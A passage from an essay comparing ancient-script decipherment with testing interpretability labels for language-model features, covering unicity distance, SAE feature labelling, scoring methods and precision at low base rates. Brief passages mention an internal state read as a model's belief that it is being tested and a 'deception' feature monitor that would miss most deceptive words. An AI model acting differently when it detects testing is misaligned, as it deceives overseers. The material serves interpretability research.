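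Other specialists disagree about whether the script has been deciphered. FAMSI, a foundation for Mesoamerican research, describes the decipherment as widely accepted, and Mora Marin (2019) treats Zoquean as the established language of the texts. But Coe and Houston regard the script as undeciphered.

### Who should run the test?

Each test of the Isthmian values came out as the people running it expected:

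| Text | Approximate length | Who applied the values | Result they reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Boyle mask | 23 signs | Kaufman and Justeson | A text about bean plants |
| Side of the La Mojarra slab | 35 signs | Justeson and Kaufman | A coherent text about the ruler |
| Teotihuacan-style mask | 101 signs | Houston and Coe | Nonsense |

They may all have acted in good faith. Decipherers know the system best, which helps them see how a difficult passage might fit it but also makes them likely to find a way to make it fit. Critics have less reason to be patient with a passage that looks wrong. Anderson, himself a critic, suggested that *Science* should have asked a decipherment expert from outside the field to review the 1993 article.

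The sealed translations of 1857 suggest a fairer procedure. The decipherers would first publish their proposed sign values and spelling rules, along with a list of signs they could not read. Someone who doesn't know those values would then draw the signs of a new text, so that expectations could not affect the transcription. The decipherers and an outsider would translate the text separately and give their versions to a third party. New texts are hard to find, however. Pérez de Lara and Justeson (2006), in *Photographic Documentation of Monuments with Epi-Olmec Script/Imagery*, expected one about every 10 to 20 years.

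### A second language that fits

Another way to test a reading, without a new text, is to try to construct a rival. Vonk (2020), in *Yet Another "Decipherment"*, read the same Isthmian texts as proto-Huastecan, an early form of a branch of the Mayan languages. Justeson and Kaufman had said that the evidence did not fit a Mayan language. Vonk's reading was still consistent, though he offered it only as a "what-if study" and did not believe it was correct. He also illustrated how one might apply the approach to Greek, Latin, Spanish and German, which nobody spoke in ancient Mexico.

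An interpretation is identifiable when the evidence allows only one, apart from trivial differences. If two unrelated languages both give consistent readings of the same texts, the texts are not enough to identify the language, and consistency is no reason to prefer either reading. Vonk concluded that the inscriptions give no evidence that their writers spoke a language of the Mixe-Zoquean family, which includes Zoquean.

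His result doesn't show that Justeson and Kaufman are wrong. One of two rival readings may be true, and other evidence may support it. Mora Marin points out that other languages of the region borrowed many Mixe-Zoquean words for things connected with the spread of Olmec culture. Those loanwords make it more likely that the scribes spoke Zoquean, but they don't show which syllable any sign stands for.

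A fair comparison would also have to count the extra hypotheses each reading needs. Anderson complained that Justeson and Kaufman added hypotheses whenever their starting point led to a mismatch, including a word order that differed from the one linguists had previously reconstructed for the language. If the Huastecan reading needs many more such hypotheses, the two don't fit equally well.

### How much text is enough?

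A short message in a simple English cipher can have several readings for the same reason. In a substitution cipher, the writer replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, always the same one. The word XYX could be DAD, MUM, POP or EYE, and nothing in the word can decide between them. In a whole paragraph, normally only one set of replacements will produce English. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, worked out in the 1940s roughly how long a message has to be before it has only one solution. He called this length the unicity distance:

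U = H(K) / D

H(K) is the entropy of the key, which measures in bits how many keys the decipherer has to choose from, with each extra bit doubling the number. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange 26 letters, or roughly 2⁸⁸, so H(K) is about 88 bits. D is the redundancy of each letter. A letter chosen at random from 26 would carry 4.7 bits of information, but a letter in ordinary English carries only about 1.5, because its neighbours make it partly predictable. D is the difference, 3.2 bits. Dividing 88 by 3.2 gives about 28 letters.

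The formula works because a wrong key usually turns the message into a jumble, and the chance that a jumble happens to be English shrinks with every letter. For 20 letters, the chance is about 1 in 2⁶⁴, so among 2⁸⁸ keys, around 17 million (2²⁴) wrong ones would still produce English, although many of these differ only in letters that the message doesn't use. For 40 letters, the chance is 1 in 2¹²⁸, so the chance that any wrong key would produce English is about one in a trillion.

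This assumes strict rules. Suppose that the decipherer may also adjust each letter after applying the key, much as a reader of Linear B may take ka as either ka or ga. With two permitted readings for each letter, a jumble offers two chances of making sense at every position, which removes one bit of redundancy. Four permitted readings remove two bits, and eight remove three:

| Permitted readings of each letter | Redundancy left, in bits | Letters needed |
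| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.2 | 28 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 40 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 73 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 440 |
| 10 | below zero | no length is enough |

A free choice of language also raises the amount of text needed, but only slightly if the languages are well documented. Choosing among a thousand of them adds about 10 bits to the key, which requires about three more letters of text. The increase is much greater for a vanished or reconstructed language whose words the decipherer can partly decide along the way, because each such decision acts as another permitted reading and the number of decisions grows with the text.

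### The Phaistos Disc

The Phaistos Disc is a clay disc from Crete with a spiral of stamped signs on each face. It has 241 signs of 45 kinds, and nobody has found another text like it. Alice Kober, whose work on word endings helped Ventris decipher Linear B, wrote in 1948 that people had "translated" the disc several times but very little could be done with it.

A rough calculation shows why. In 1940 Ventris guessed that the full script had not many more than 60 signs, each standing for a syllable. There are about 2²³² ways to assign 45 signs different syllables from a list of 60. If each sign had three bits of redundancy, which is only a guess, about 77 signs would be enough to single out one solution, and the disc has three times as many. If the decipherer allowed four readings per sign, they would need 232 signs, nearly the whole disc. If they allowed eight, no amount of text would be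 enough. The disc might be long enough for someone who already knew the language and its spelling rules, but nobody knows either.

Scholars disagree even on some basic facts about the text. Arthur Evans took some signs as whole words and counted 60 per cent of the sign groups as having only one or two signs. Ventris took every sign as a syllable and put the figure at 8 per cent. Evans read the spiral from the inside out, whereas Kober and Ventris read it from the outside in. One pair of signs, a helmeted head and a shield, begins about 30 per cent of the groups if Ventris was right about the direction, and ends them if Evans was. A decipherer looking for grammar would find prefixes in the first case and suffixes in the second.

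Palaima quotes Elizabeth Barber, who wrote in her 1974 handbook on archaeological decipherment that the disc offers too little statistical information to prove or disprove a claimed decipherment. People usually expose a false reading by trying it on another text, but there is no other text. The lack of a refutation is therefore no evidence for a reading of the disc.

### Rules that could read anything

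Douglas Young objected, in effect, that Ventris's spelling rules for Linear B left no redundancy. He wrote in 1965 that people who spelled out bits of English or Latin by these rules could often turn them into Greek as plausible as anything Ventris and Chadwick had published. He told of an Oxford scholar at a college dinner who converted the names of all the Fellows present into Linear B syllables and found that every one could be read as the name of a Greek god.

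Palaima doubts that this happened. Young doesn't name the college or the Fellows, or say how many there were. When Palaima converts Young's own name, he gets *do-u-ka-ra jo-u-ka*, which does not resemble any god's name. The names of five other critics and sceptics give no gods either. He also points out that the Cypriot syllabary has similar ambiguities, yet people in Cyprus wrote Greek with it for at least 500 years. He compares Young's game to the old joke that *ghoti* could spell "fish", with *gh* as in "tough", although English never uses *gh* for an f sound at the beginning of a word. A reader who ignores such restrictions will find far more possible readings than the script allows.

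Palaima's reply is convincing about the dinner. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that the rules turn some random text into fragments of Greek, because six names are a small sample and gods are a narrow category. A null control, which runs the same procedure where there is nothing to find, would measure this directly. Researchers could mix passages from real tablets with random strings of the same signs, ask several experts to read them all without knowing which were which, and count the Greek words. The random strings would probably yield a few short words, but would be very unlikely to yield any that fitted a row of drawings as closely as those on the tripod tablet do.

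Young's charge better describes attempts to read the Indus script, which survives mainly on small soapstone seals from what are now Pakistan and India. Hammer (2025) reports in *Decoding the lost scripts of the ancient world* that 90 per cent of the inscriptions have fewer than four signs and the longest has 14. Asko Parpola, a Finnish Indologist, proposed that the language was an early relative of Tamil and that the scribes wrote in puns. The Tamil word *min* means both "fish" and "star", so a picture of a fish could stand for a star. Parpola read a line dividing the fish as *pasu*, which can mean "half" or "green", and so interpreted the whole sign as "green star", the planet Mercury.

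Others have started from the same language family and reached different results. Iravatham Mahadevan, Parpola's former collaborator, thought the fish was a sea nymph. Sukumar Rajagopal, a software engineer, reads many of the seals as records of events in the sky, while another amateur, Sumangali Kidambi Venkatesan, reads most of them as shipping instructions. Puns give each picture several possible words and each word several possible meanings, and an inscription of three or four signs can't rule many of them out. At most one of these readings of the seals can be right, and the inscriptions alone don't show which.

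### Linear Elamite, a dispute still open

Linear Elamite was the script of Elam, a Bronze Age kingdom in what is now south-western Iran. The French archaeologist François Desset and four colleagues announced in 2022 that they had worked out the sound of every sign. Their case is stronger than the ones for the Indus script or the Phaistos Disc because it starts from a stone inscribed in both Linear Elamite and Akkadian cuneiform, which scholars can read. The stone comes from Susa, the Elamite capital. In 1905 the German linguist Ferdinand Bork matched the names of a king, Puzur-Sušinak, and a god, Insušinak, in the two texts and worked out the sounds of seven signs, but progress then stalled for lack of inscriptions.

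In 2015 Desset photographed ten silver vessels and fragments in a private collection in London, which carried 759 signs in total. Two years later he noticed a recurring group of four signs. The first was *shi*, one of Bork's values, and the last two were identical. The group would spell Šilhaha, the name of an Elamite king, if it read *shi-l-ha-ha*. Another recurring group contained Bork's *r*, and Desset read it as *e-pa-r-ti*, or Eparti, who was probably Šilhaha's father. The two names gave him five new values in about 15 minutes, and he found more names when he applied them to other texts.

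Peter Daniels, a specialist in writing systems whom Zender quotes, uses the term "virtual bilingual" for something already known, such as a list of kings, that an undeciphered text might contain. He thinks choosing the wrong one is the most common cause of failed decipherments. Šilhaha looks like a fairly safe choice, since few names end in a doubled syllable and the name of a related king turned up nearby in the same search. But Desset chose both names himself, so the best evidence for his sound values is how well they work in other inscriptions.

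Desset now says he can sound out 1,810 of the 1,863 known signs, the rest being too worn to read. He counts 77 different signs and believes they are all purely phonetic, which would make this the oldest known purely phonetic script. He admits that he understands only a few of the words, because Elamite has no known relatives. If he is right, Linear Elamite can be read aloud but is mostly not understood, like Etruscan.

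Jacob Dahl, an Oxford specialist in ancient Mesopotamia, told Hammer that the claim of a purely phonetic script was "certainly not correct". He suspects that some of the signs stand for whole words, and he thinks it is far too early to declare success when so much of the vocabulary and grammar, and the values of some signs, remain unknown. These objections don't affect the seven values from the bilingual, and many of Desset's other values could also be right even if the script includes some word signs. Dahl still called much of the work "complete rubbish". The dispute remained unresolved at the start of 2026.

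The silver vessels are a further difficulty because they carry about 41 per cent of all known Linear Elamite signs, and their owners have no documents showing where they came from. The family says a grandfather dug them up in Iran, but other experts have suspected forgery. Tests found that the alloy is consistent with other vessels of the period, though a forger could have engraved old silver. Desset argues that no forger could have produced so much coherent text. This argument is partly circular, because he judges the text coherent using sign values he derived largely from the vessels. It would be much stronger if someone derived the values from the excavated inscriptions alone and then found that they gave coherent text on the vessels.

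## Which of these standards carry over to a neural network?

The tests that separated good decipherments from bad ones all have counterparts for feature labels. Some are much easier to run on a network than on a clay tablet, and some give weaker evidence when applied to a network.

| Standard | What it asked of a decipherment | Counterpart for a feature label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unseen tablet | The sound values made sense of a text that nobody had used to find them | Write the label from one set of passages, then use it to predict where the feature will and won't fire in another set |
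| Sealed independent translations | Several people translated one new text without conferring, and others compared the results | Give separate explainers different passages for one feature, and ask a third party whether their labels predict the same firing |
| Biscript | A parallel text in a known script fixed or checked the values | Label the features of a network whose workings somebody already knows, and compare the labels with the right answers |
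| Values that constrain one another | A change to one value spoiled other words | Check that changing one feature alters connected features as all their labels predict |
| A method that must fail on nonsense | The rules did not turn random signs into sensible text | Run the whole labelling procedure on a network with random weights and check that the labels score badly |
| Agreed sign list | Scholars settled which marks were variants of one sign | Train several dictionaries on one network and check that the same features turn up |

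The test on unseen text carries over almost unchanged. Independent labelling carries over too, but two language models may agree because they learned from much the same text, just as the translators of 1857 agreed partly because they shared a table of sound values.

The biscript changes more when applied to a neural network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes RASP, a programming language whose programs can be compiled into the weights of a transformer, so whoever wrote the program knows what the network computes. The Rosetta Stone gave values for signs that recur on other Egyptian monuments, but the features of a compiled network don't recur in Claude or GPT. Testing a labelling method on a compiled network can therefore show that the method is reliable, but it can't supply a label for any feature of another model.

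Ordinary feature labelling makes little use of mutual constraint, where changing one interpretation forces changes to others. Ventris could not change one sign's value without also changing the values of other signs in its row and column of his grid. An explainer usually labels each feature without seeing the labels of the others, so a mistake in one label does not affect the rest. The constraint has to come from connections inside the network. Suppose a feature labelled "France" in one layer helps to activate a feature labelled "Paris" in a later one. Replacing "France" with "Germany" should then activate "Berlin". If it activates an unrelated feature instead, at least one of the labels is probably wrong.

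### More text than any decipherer had

*Advanced Techniques for the Decipherment of Ancient Scripts* (Ferrara and Tamburini, 2022) reports fewer than 2,000 inscriptions in Linear A, an undeciphered script from Crete, and fewer than 300 in Cypro-Minoan, from Cyprus. Linear B had about 3,000. A researcher can run a language model on any available text and write more as needed. Kober had to find her related words among the surviving tablets, but someone testing the "cancellations" label can write two sentences that differ only in whether the match went ahead.

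Researchers can also alter the network by setting a feature to zero, or to the value it would have had on some other input, and see what the model writes next. No decipherer could change a sign on a tablet and see how a Mycenaean clerk would respond. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare this to having unrestricted access to a living brain, limited only by the amount of computing required. They add that many philosophers and scientists have expected that even such access would leave thought largely unexplained.

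Unlimited text doesn't help confirm a decipherment if the rules are too loose, as with a cipher that allows ten readings for every letter. A feature label such as "things changing" is similarly loose, because a determined reader could find some change in most passages. Testers therefore have to decide what counts as a match before they look at the new passages.

### No agreed list of signs

Ferrara and Tamburini divide decipherment into six steps, beginning with an inventory of signs. Emmett Bennett did most of this work for Linear B. Antigone Journal's *Cracking the Code of Linear B* (2024) credits him with establishing which shapes were variants of the same sign and which were different signs. Nobody has managed this for Rongorongo, the script of Easter Island, because many of its signs look extremely similar.

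Interpretability researchers have no agreed inventory either. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that an SAE's dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately without being the only one that does. Some differences between dictionaries are trivial. If one SAE's directions are all twice as long as another's and its coefficients are half as large, the sums are the same.

The features to be labelled can also vary from one SAE to another. In splitting, one SAE might have a single feature for animals where another has separate features for pets, livestock and wild animals. In absorption, a specialised feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. An "animals" feature might fire on cats and horses but not on dogs, because a "dogs" feature already carries the information that a dog is an animal. For the same reason, an inactive "deception" feature is poor evidence that the model has not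 represented deception.

A large language model also has millions of features, far more than a script has signs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that tracing features and testing them by intervention takes a great deal of human effort for each prompt, which means few features can get the attention that Ventris and his critics gave to single signs.

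According to Ferrara and Tamburini, scholars have not settled whether the Indus signs and Rongorongo record speech at all. If they don't, they have no sound values to find. Likewise, an SAE direction may not match anything a person would name. In that case, even the best English label only roughly describes when the direction fires.

### What would make a label true?

The reading "tripod" for *ti-ri-po* is correct if that is what the scribe at Pylos meant by it. This test can't be applied to a neural network's features, because nobody meant anything by them. Philosophers face a similar problem in explaining how brain states have meaning, and their theories suggest what might replace the scribe's intention as the standard.

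The simplest standard is correlation, by which the label "cancelled events" is true if the feature fires when a text is about cancelled events. That may be enough for a label that only describes firing, but it doesn't show that the model represents cancellations. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without any cognitive system. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. A powerful enough decoder might recover the word they spell from the ripples, but the pond does not represent that word. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) adds that a representation can be false, while information, as the paper uses the term, is always true.

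The philosopher Nicholas Shea offers an account of representation that does not require an author. In his view, representations are internal states that have some exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation, and take part in internal processes that serve a task. He says learning and natural selection tend to produce such states. On this account, training would give a language model's internal states their meaning, as a scribe's intention does for the signs on a tablet.

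Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas of this kind into conditions that researchers can test. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets all three:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

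Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they define it completely.

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the property from the activations. The amount of information is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before observing the activation h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty afterwards. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h). Suppose half of a set of sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe's expected loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about grammatical number.

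To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher has to remove that information from the activation, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether the model performs its task worse. Leaving the rest unchanged is difficult. Harding's example is BERT, an early language model from Google, filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". To choose "waves" over "wave", BERT may need both the number of each noun and the grammatical structure of the sentence. The same activations can carry information about both, so removing one may damage the other.

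The misrepresentation condition is meant to explain failures. Harding imagines BERT wrongly classifying "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an activation can represent a noun as a verb.

Under these conditions, evidence of when a feature fires supports only the first part of a label's claim about what the model represents. The researcher also needs evidence that later computation uses the information, and a way to distinguish the network's mistakes from errors in the label.

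It is hard to tell an error by the network from an error in the label. Suppose feature 4,112 fires on "The clerk cancelled the stamp". The label "cancelled events" may be right, and the network may have misclassified the stamp as an event. Or the label should have been "cancelled events and cancelled stamps", and the network has made no error. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that almost carries out a simple algorithm, and note that a more complicated algorithm with the exception built in would fit it perfectly. Calling the exception an error therefore means preferring the simpler description, even though it fits slightly worse. They suggest this could be reasonable if the simpler description predicts more, or if the wider system tends to correct the exception.

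Chadwick made a similar choice when he found the form for two vessels beside the number 1. He could call it a scribe's mistake because the other entries on the tablet followed the rule. A researcher who attributes a misfire to a mistake by the network should have comparable evidence, such as later output that treats the stamp as a cancelled event. Without it, the researcher could protect the label from any counterevidence by dismissing every failed hard negative as the network's mistake.

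*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation condition because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task, because this makes claims about representation less general. On Harding's task-relative account, evidence from a model summarising news would not establish what the same feature represents when the model writes code. Even someone who prefers the more general notion would need to test the feature's label on both tasks before relying on it in both.

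### A script that people can pronounce but barely understand

Ferrara and Tamburini distinguish reading a script from deciphering it. Reading means applying sound values to the signs systematically. Deciphering also requires identifying or reconstructing the language, including its grammar. Scholars can read Etruscan, but they have barely reconstructed its grammar. Most of the texts are dedications, epitaphs and names engraved on mirrors, which contain little else that scholars can use, and even bilingual inscriptions have not helped much.

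A feature is in a similar state when its label predicts only when it fires. The researcher knows when feature 4,112 will fire, as an Etruscan scholar knows how an epitaph sounded, but does not know what later layers do with it. It might make the model more likely to mention refunds, help it choose a tense, or have no effect. The label is also more misleading than an Etruscan text, because someone who recognises the English word "deception" may easily think they understand the feature, while someone reading unfamiliar Etruscan words aloud knows they haven't understood them.

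Šekrst and Geld raise the same concern about natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into an English description and then back into an activation. Training rewards a description if the original activation can be recovered from it. A description could make recovery possible by identifying the activation, much as a shelf number identifies a library book, while being wrong about what the activation does.

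Interventions can show what a feature does, but a successful intervention may still mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with activations of three numbers. The activation is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B. The model outputs the sum of the last two numbers, which is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the third number produces the whole difference in output.

Suppose a researcher thinks that the direction (1, 1, 0) carries the difference, and copies A's value along that direction into B. B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0), and its output changes from 0 to 1, the same as A's. The third number is still 0, though, so the route that normally produces the difference played no part. The edit picked up a signal from a number that the model ignores and moved it into one that is normally inactive. A label for this direction could pass both a firing test and an output test and still be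 wrong about how the unedited model works.

### Could two rival labels both fit everything?

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that even human speech has no single correct translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains his argument. A translator meets someone who speaks an entirely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator writes down "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker agrees when the translator points at a rabbit and disagrees when the translator points at an owl.

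A second translator writes down "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so the speaker's answers support this translation equally well. Quine held that any facts about meaning must be facts about observable behaviour. Since the behaviour fits both translations, he concluded that neither is uniquely correct, not merely that the translators lacked the evidence to choose between them.

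If Quine's argument applies to features, two labels could fit everything a feature does, and no fact would make one right and the other wrong. Testing the feature on more passages can usually decide between competing labels, such as "cancellations" and "scheduled events". "The day after Monday" and "the day before Wednesday" are closer to Quine's case, because both describe Tuesday. Either label works for someone who only wants to know when the feature fires.

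A common reply to Quine, M. G. Yoes reports, is that his conclusion is hardly surprising given his behaviourist assumptions. A translator who could examine the speaker's brain would have more evidence, and researchers can examine a network's internals. But this access doesn't guarantee a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several different parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, one part could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network.

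Sutter and others proved a more extreme result in 2025, which Geiger and colleagues discuss. If researchers may use any mapping between a network's states and an algorithm's steps, a network that gives the right answers and meets a few other conditions implements every algorithm for the task that could fit inside it. Young made much the same complaint about the freedom that Ventris's spelling rules allowed.

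They answer that a good explanation should predict what the system will do in new cases. They imagine a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both pairs differ. If the child is really comparing relations, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A contrived mapping fitted to the cases already seen is unlikely to make such predictions. To test a feature's label this way, researchers would fix in advance which direction and threshold count as the feature firing, then test the label on kinds of text that the explainer never saw.

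*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) notes that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. It proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. Under a similar rule for labels, rival labels that lead to all the same predictions would count as one label in different words.

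Some philosophers think Quine's conclusion is too strong. McGinn, in *Determinacy of Translation*, says Quine's doctrine should be called "indeterminacy of some translation", since people do translate foreign languages. Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, argues that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and that the degree is probably not very high. Feature labels are likely to vary in how indeterminate they are, too. A label for a feature that fires on one particular misspelling leaves little room for rival interpretations, while a label that attributes guilt or a belief to the model leaves much more.

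Šekrst and Geld give the example of researchers who had evidence that an internal state differed between tests and real use, and interpreted it as the model's belief that it was being tested. A state that tracked whether prompts looked artificial would have passed the same checks. These two interpretations do predict different results for prompts that look artificial but are plainly not tests, and a researcher could write such prompts.

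### How the survey grades evidence

The grades that Lamsiyah and colleagues give to feature labels are one row of a table that covers four kinds of claim:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature description | Only selected activating examples support the label | The label predicts firing on unseen positive and negative examples | The label holds up on hard negatives and counterexamples, and distinguishes the feature from similar ones |
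| Prediction or diagnosis | A correlation in the training data | Accurate predictions on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | Tests of generalisation and calibration, with matched supervision and checks for confounding and leaked data |
| Mechanistic role | Features that fire together, or changes in behaviour without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Controlled changes of meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other possible routes |
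| Task control | A few selected successes | Better results than a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Matched baselines, with tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

Separate grades reveal the Etruscan problem. There can be strong evidence that a label describes when a feature fires, but only weak evidence that the feature plays any role in the model's computation.

The standards in the row for descriptions are close to those decipherers use. A label known to fit only the examples it was based on is like sound values that nobody has tried on a new text. Hard negatives resemble the pots on the tripod tablet, which differed in the number of handles, the detail that the words had to match. Requiring a description to distinguish its feature from similar ones also adds a little of the mutual constraint that Ventris's grid provided.

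The survey discusses models with random weights, the counterpart of the nonsense test, and artificial data with a known dictionary, the counterpart of the biscript, but its table does not require either at any grade. The table also leaves out independent translation. The survey mentions checking whether features recur across separately trained dictionaries, but that tests the sign list rather than the translations. A label could earn the highest grade even if one language model wrote it, composed the hard negatives and judged the results. If that model tended to mislabel innocent passages as secretive, the same bias could affect all three steps.

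## Does the label predict when the feature fires on unseen text?

A label that describes when a feature fires should also predict when it fires on new text. Researchers can therefore test a label on text that nobody used to write it, much as Blegen tested Ventris's sound values. They give the label and new passages to a language model, called the scorer, which predicts where the feature fires without access to the feature's values. The scorer has no other information about the feature, so if it predicts well, the label must contain useful information. Poor predictions mean that either the label is wrong or the scorer misinterpreted it.

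### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, ran this test on a large scale at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. GPT-4 then read each label alongside some text and predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each word, a step called simulation. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values:

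r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)² )

a is the actual value on a word, s is the simulated value, and ā and s̄ are their averages. The score is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Suppose the label is "cancelled or postponed events" and the sentence is "The match was called off":

| | The | match | was | called | off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
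| Actual value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Simulated value | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

The simulator wrongly predicted that the feature would fire on "match", and the correlation is 0.80. Predictions of 0, 0, 0, 2 and 3 would score a perfect 1, because correlation does not depend on overall scale.

OpenAI wrote in its summary of the work that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that the method worked less well on larger models. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels based on the neurons' responses to them.

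Simulation was also expensive. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 with earlier methods would cost about $200,000, against $1,300 for its own pipeline using the open model Llama 3.1. Paulo and colleagues, who developed that pipeline, replaced the prediction of numbers with two simpler tasks:

- **Detection:** the scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones make the feature fire.
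- **Fuzzing:** the scorer reads passages with some words marked and decides whether the marks are on the words where the feature fires. For the "cancellations" label, "Organisers have CALLED OFF Saturday's match" would be a correct marking and "ORGANISERS HAVE called off Saturday's match" an incorrect one.

Researchers often report the results as an AUC, the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Kim and colleagues explain that a label that scores high on detection and low on fuzzing has probably captured the general context but missed the particular words that matter.

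Researchers were still using these tasks in 2026. Kim and colleagues added an embedding score, which needs no scorer because it measures how close the label is in meaning to passages on which the feature does and doesn't fire. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) used detection, fuzzing and a simplified simulation, in which the scorer gives each passage a single value from 0 to 10. It concluded that pipeline choices account for most of the variation in scores. A label that scores 0.85 in one study may therefore be no better than one that scores 0.75 in another.

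Some newer methods label features without using passages. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write a label directly from a feature's direction. They used a judge model to measure how often the new labels agreed with those on Neuronpedia. Their largest model reached 56 per cent agreement on a broad sample of features whose existing labels had passed a strict quality check. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness, since the Neuronpedia labels were inferred from activating passages. A model trained on such labels could learn their typical mistakes, and repeating those mistakes would raise its agreement score.

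### How a label can score 94.5 per cent and usually be wrong

Detection tests often use similar numbers of passages on which the feature fires and passages on which it is silent. In ordinary text, most features are silent nearly all the time. Suppose a feature fires on one word in 1,000. Its label correctly predicts 90 per cent of the firings and wrongly predicts a firing on 1 per cent of the other words. In a million words, the results would be:

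| | Feature fires | Feature is silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label predicts firing | 900 | 9,990 |
| Label predicts silence | 100 | 989,010 |

On a balanced test, the label is right on 90 per cent of one half and 99 per cent of the other, which gives 94.5 per cent. But it predicts 10,890 firings in the million words, and only 900 of them happen. Its precision, the share of predicted firings that are correct, is about 8 per cent. The general formula is

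precision = rb / ( rb + f(1 − b) )

b is the base rate, the proportion of words on which the feature fires. r is the recall, the proportion of firings that the label predicts, and f is the false-alarm rate, the proportion of silent words on which it wrongly predicts a firing. For half of this label's predictions to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to 0.09 per cent. A small test can't detect that difference. With ten randomly chosen silent examples, a label with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would make no mistakes about 90 per cent of the time.

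How much the low precision matters depends on how someone uses the label. The label fits 900 of the feature's 1,000 firings, so someone who sees the feature fire and assumes the label applies will be right 90 per cent of the time. But the feature doesn't fire on 9,990 of the 10,890 words the label fits, so someone who assumes the concept is absent whenever the feature doesn't fire will often be wrong. If the label were "deception", a monitor that relied on this feature would miss eleven out of twelve deceptive words.

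### Weak firings and hard negatives

A test's result also depends on which firings it includes. Suppose feature 4,112, the invented feature labelled "cancelled or postponed events", actually tracks scheduled events and fires most strongly on cancellations. A test that used only the strongest firings would give the label a perfect score. Kim and colleagues instead divided each feature's firings into four bands by strength and took five examples from each. If cancellations filled only the top band, the label would fit just five of the twenty examples, making the mistake obvious.

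Silent passages need as much care. Passages chosen at random will mostly be about subjects such as recipes or tax law, for which "cancellations", "scheduled events" and "disappointments" all correctly predict silence. To decide between the labels, a researcher needs passages on which they disagree:

| Passage | Cancelled events | Scheduled events | Disappointments | The word "cancelled" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
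| The concert starts at eight | silent | fires | silent | silent |
| She failed her driving test | silent | silent | fires | silent |
| The clerk cancelled the stamp | silent | silent | silent | fires |
| To everyone's relief, the exam was called off | fires | fires | silent | silent |

Each label predicts a different pattern, so at most one can be entirely right. The first three passages are hard negatives for "cancelled events", and the last is a positive example that separates cancellation from disappointment. The researcher would want several passages of each kind, because a feature might respond to a single sentence for an unrelated reason.

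Hard negatives are especially good at exposing labels that are too broad. If feature 4,112 fired only on cancellations, the label "events" would still predict every firing, and few random passages would show that it was wrong. Meng and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ma and colleagues for the criticism that automatic labels can be too broad, and Lamsiyah and colleagues say that work uses counterexamples to revise labels. The revised label then needs another test on new passages, because anyone can fit a label to a counterexample they have already seen. Chadwick applied the same rule to guesses in a decipherment.

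A label can also be accurate and still fail to pick out its feature. Suppose an SAE has one feature for football results, one for player transfers and one for injuries, and an explainer labels all three "football". Each label would score well when tested against random passages, but a reader given only the label couldn't tell which of the three features would fire. Lamsiyah and colleagues credit McCann (2026) with a descriptive collision test, which checks whether a label also fits unrelated features. A simple version would use passages that activate one feature as negative examples for another.

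Kim and colleagues found a related problem, which resembles feature absorption, in a pair of features. One fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature that fired on nothing else. An expert noticed the gap only by looking at the two features side by side. The label "words beginning with sta" would seem right for the first feature until somebody tested it on "state", the most obvious hard negative.

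### Confident labels that failed

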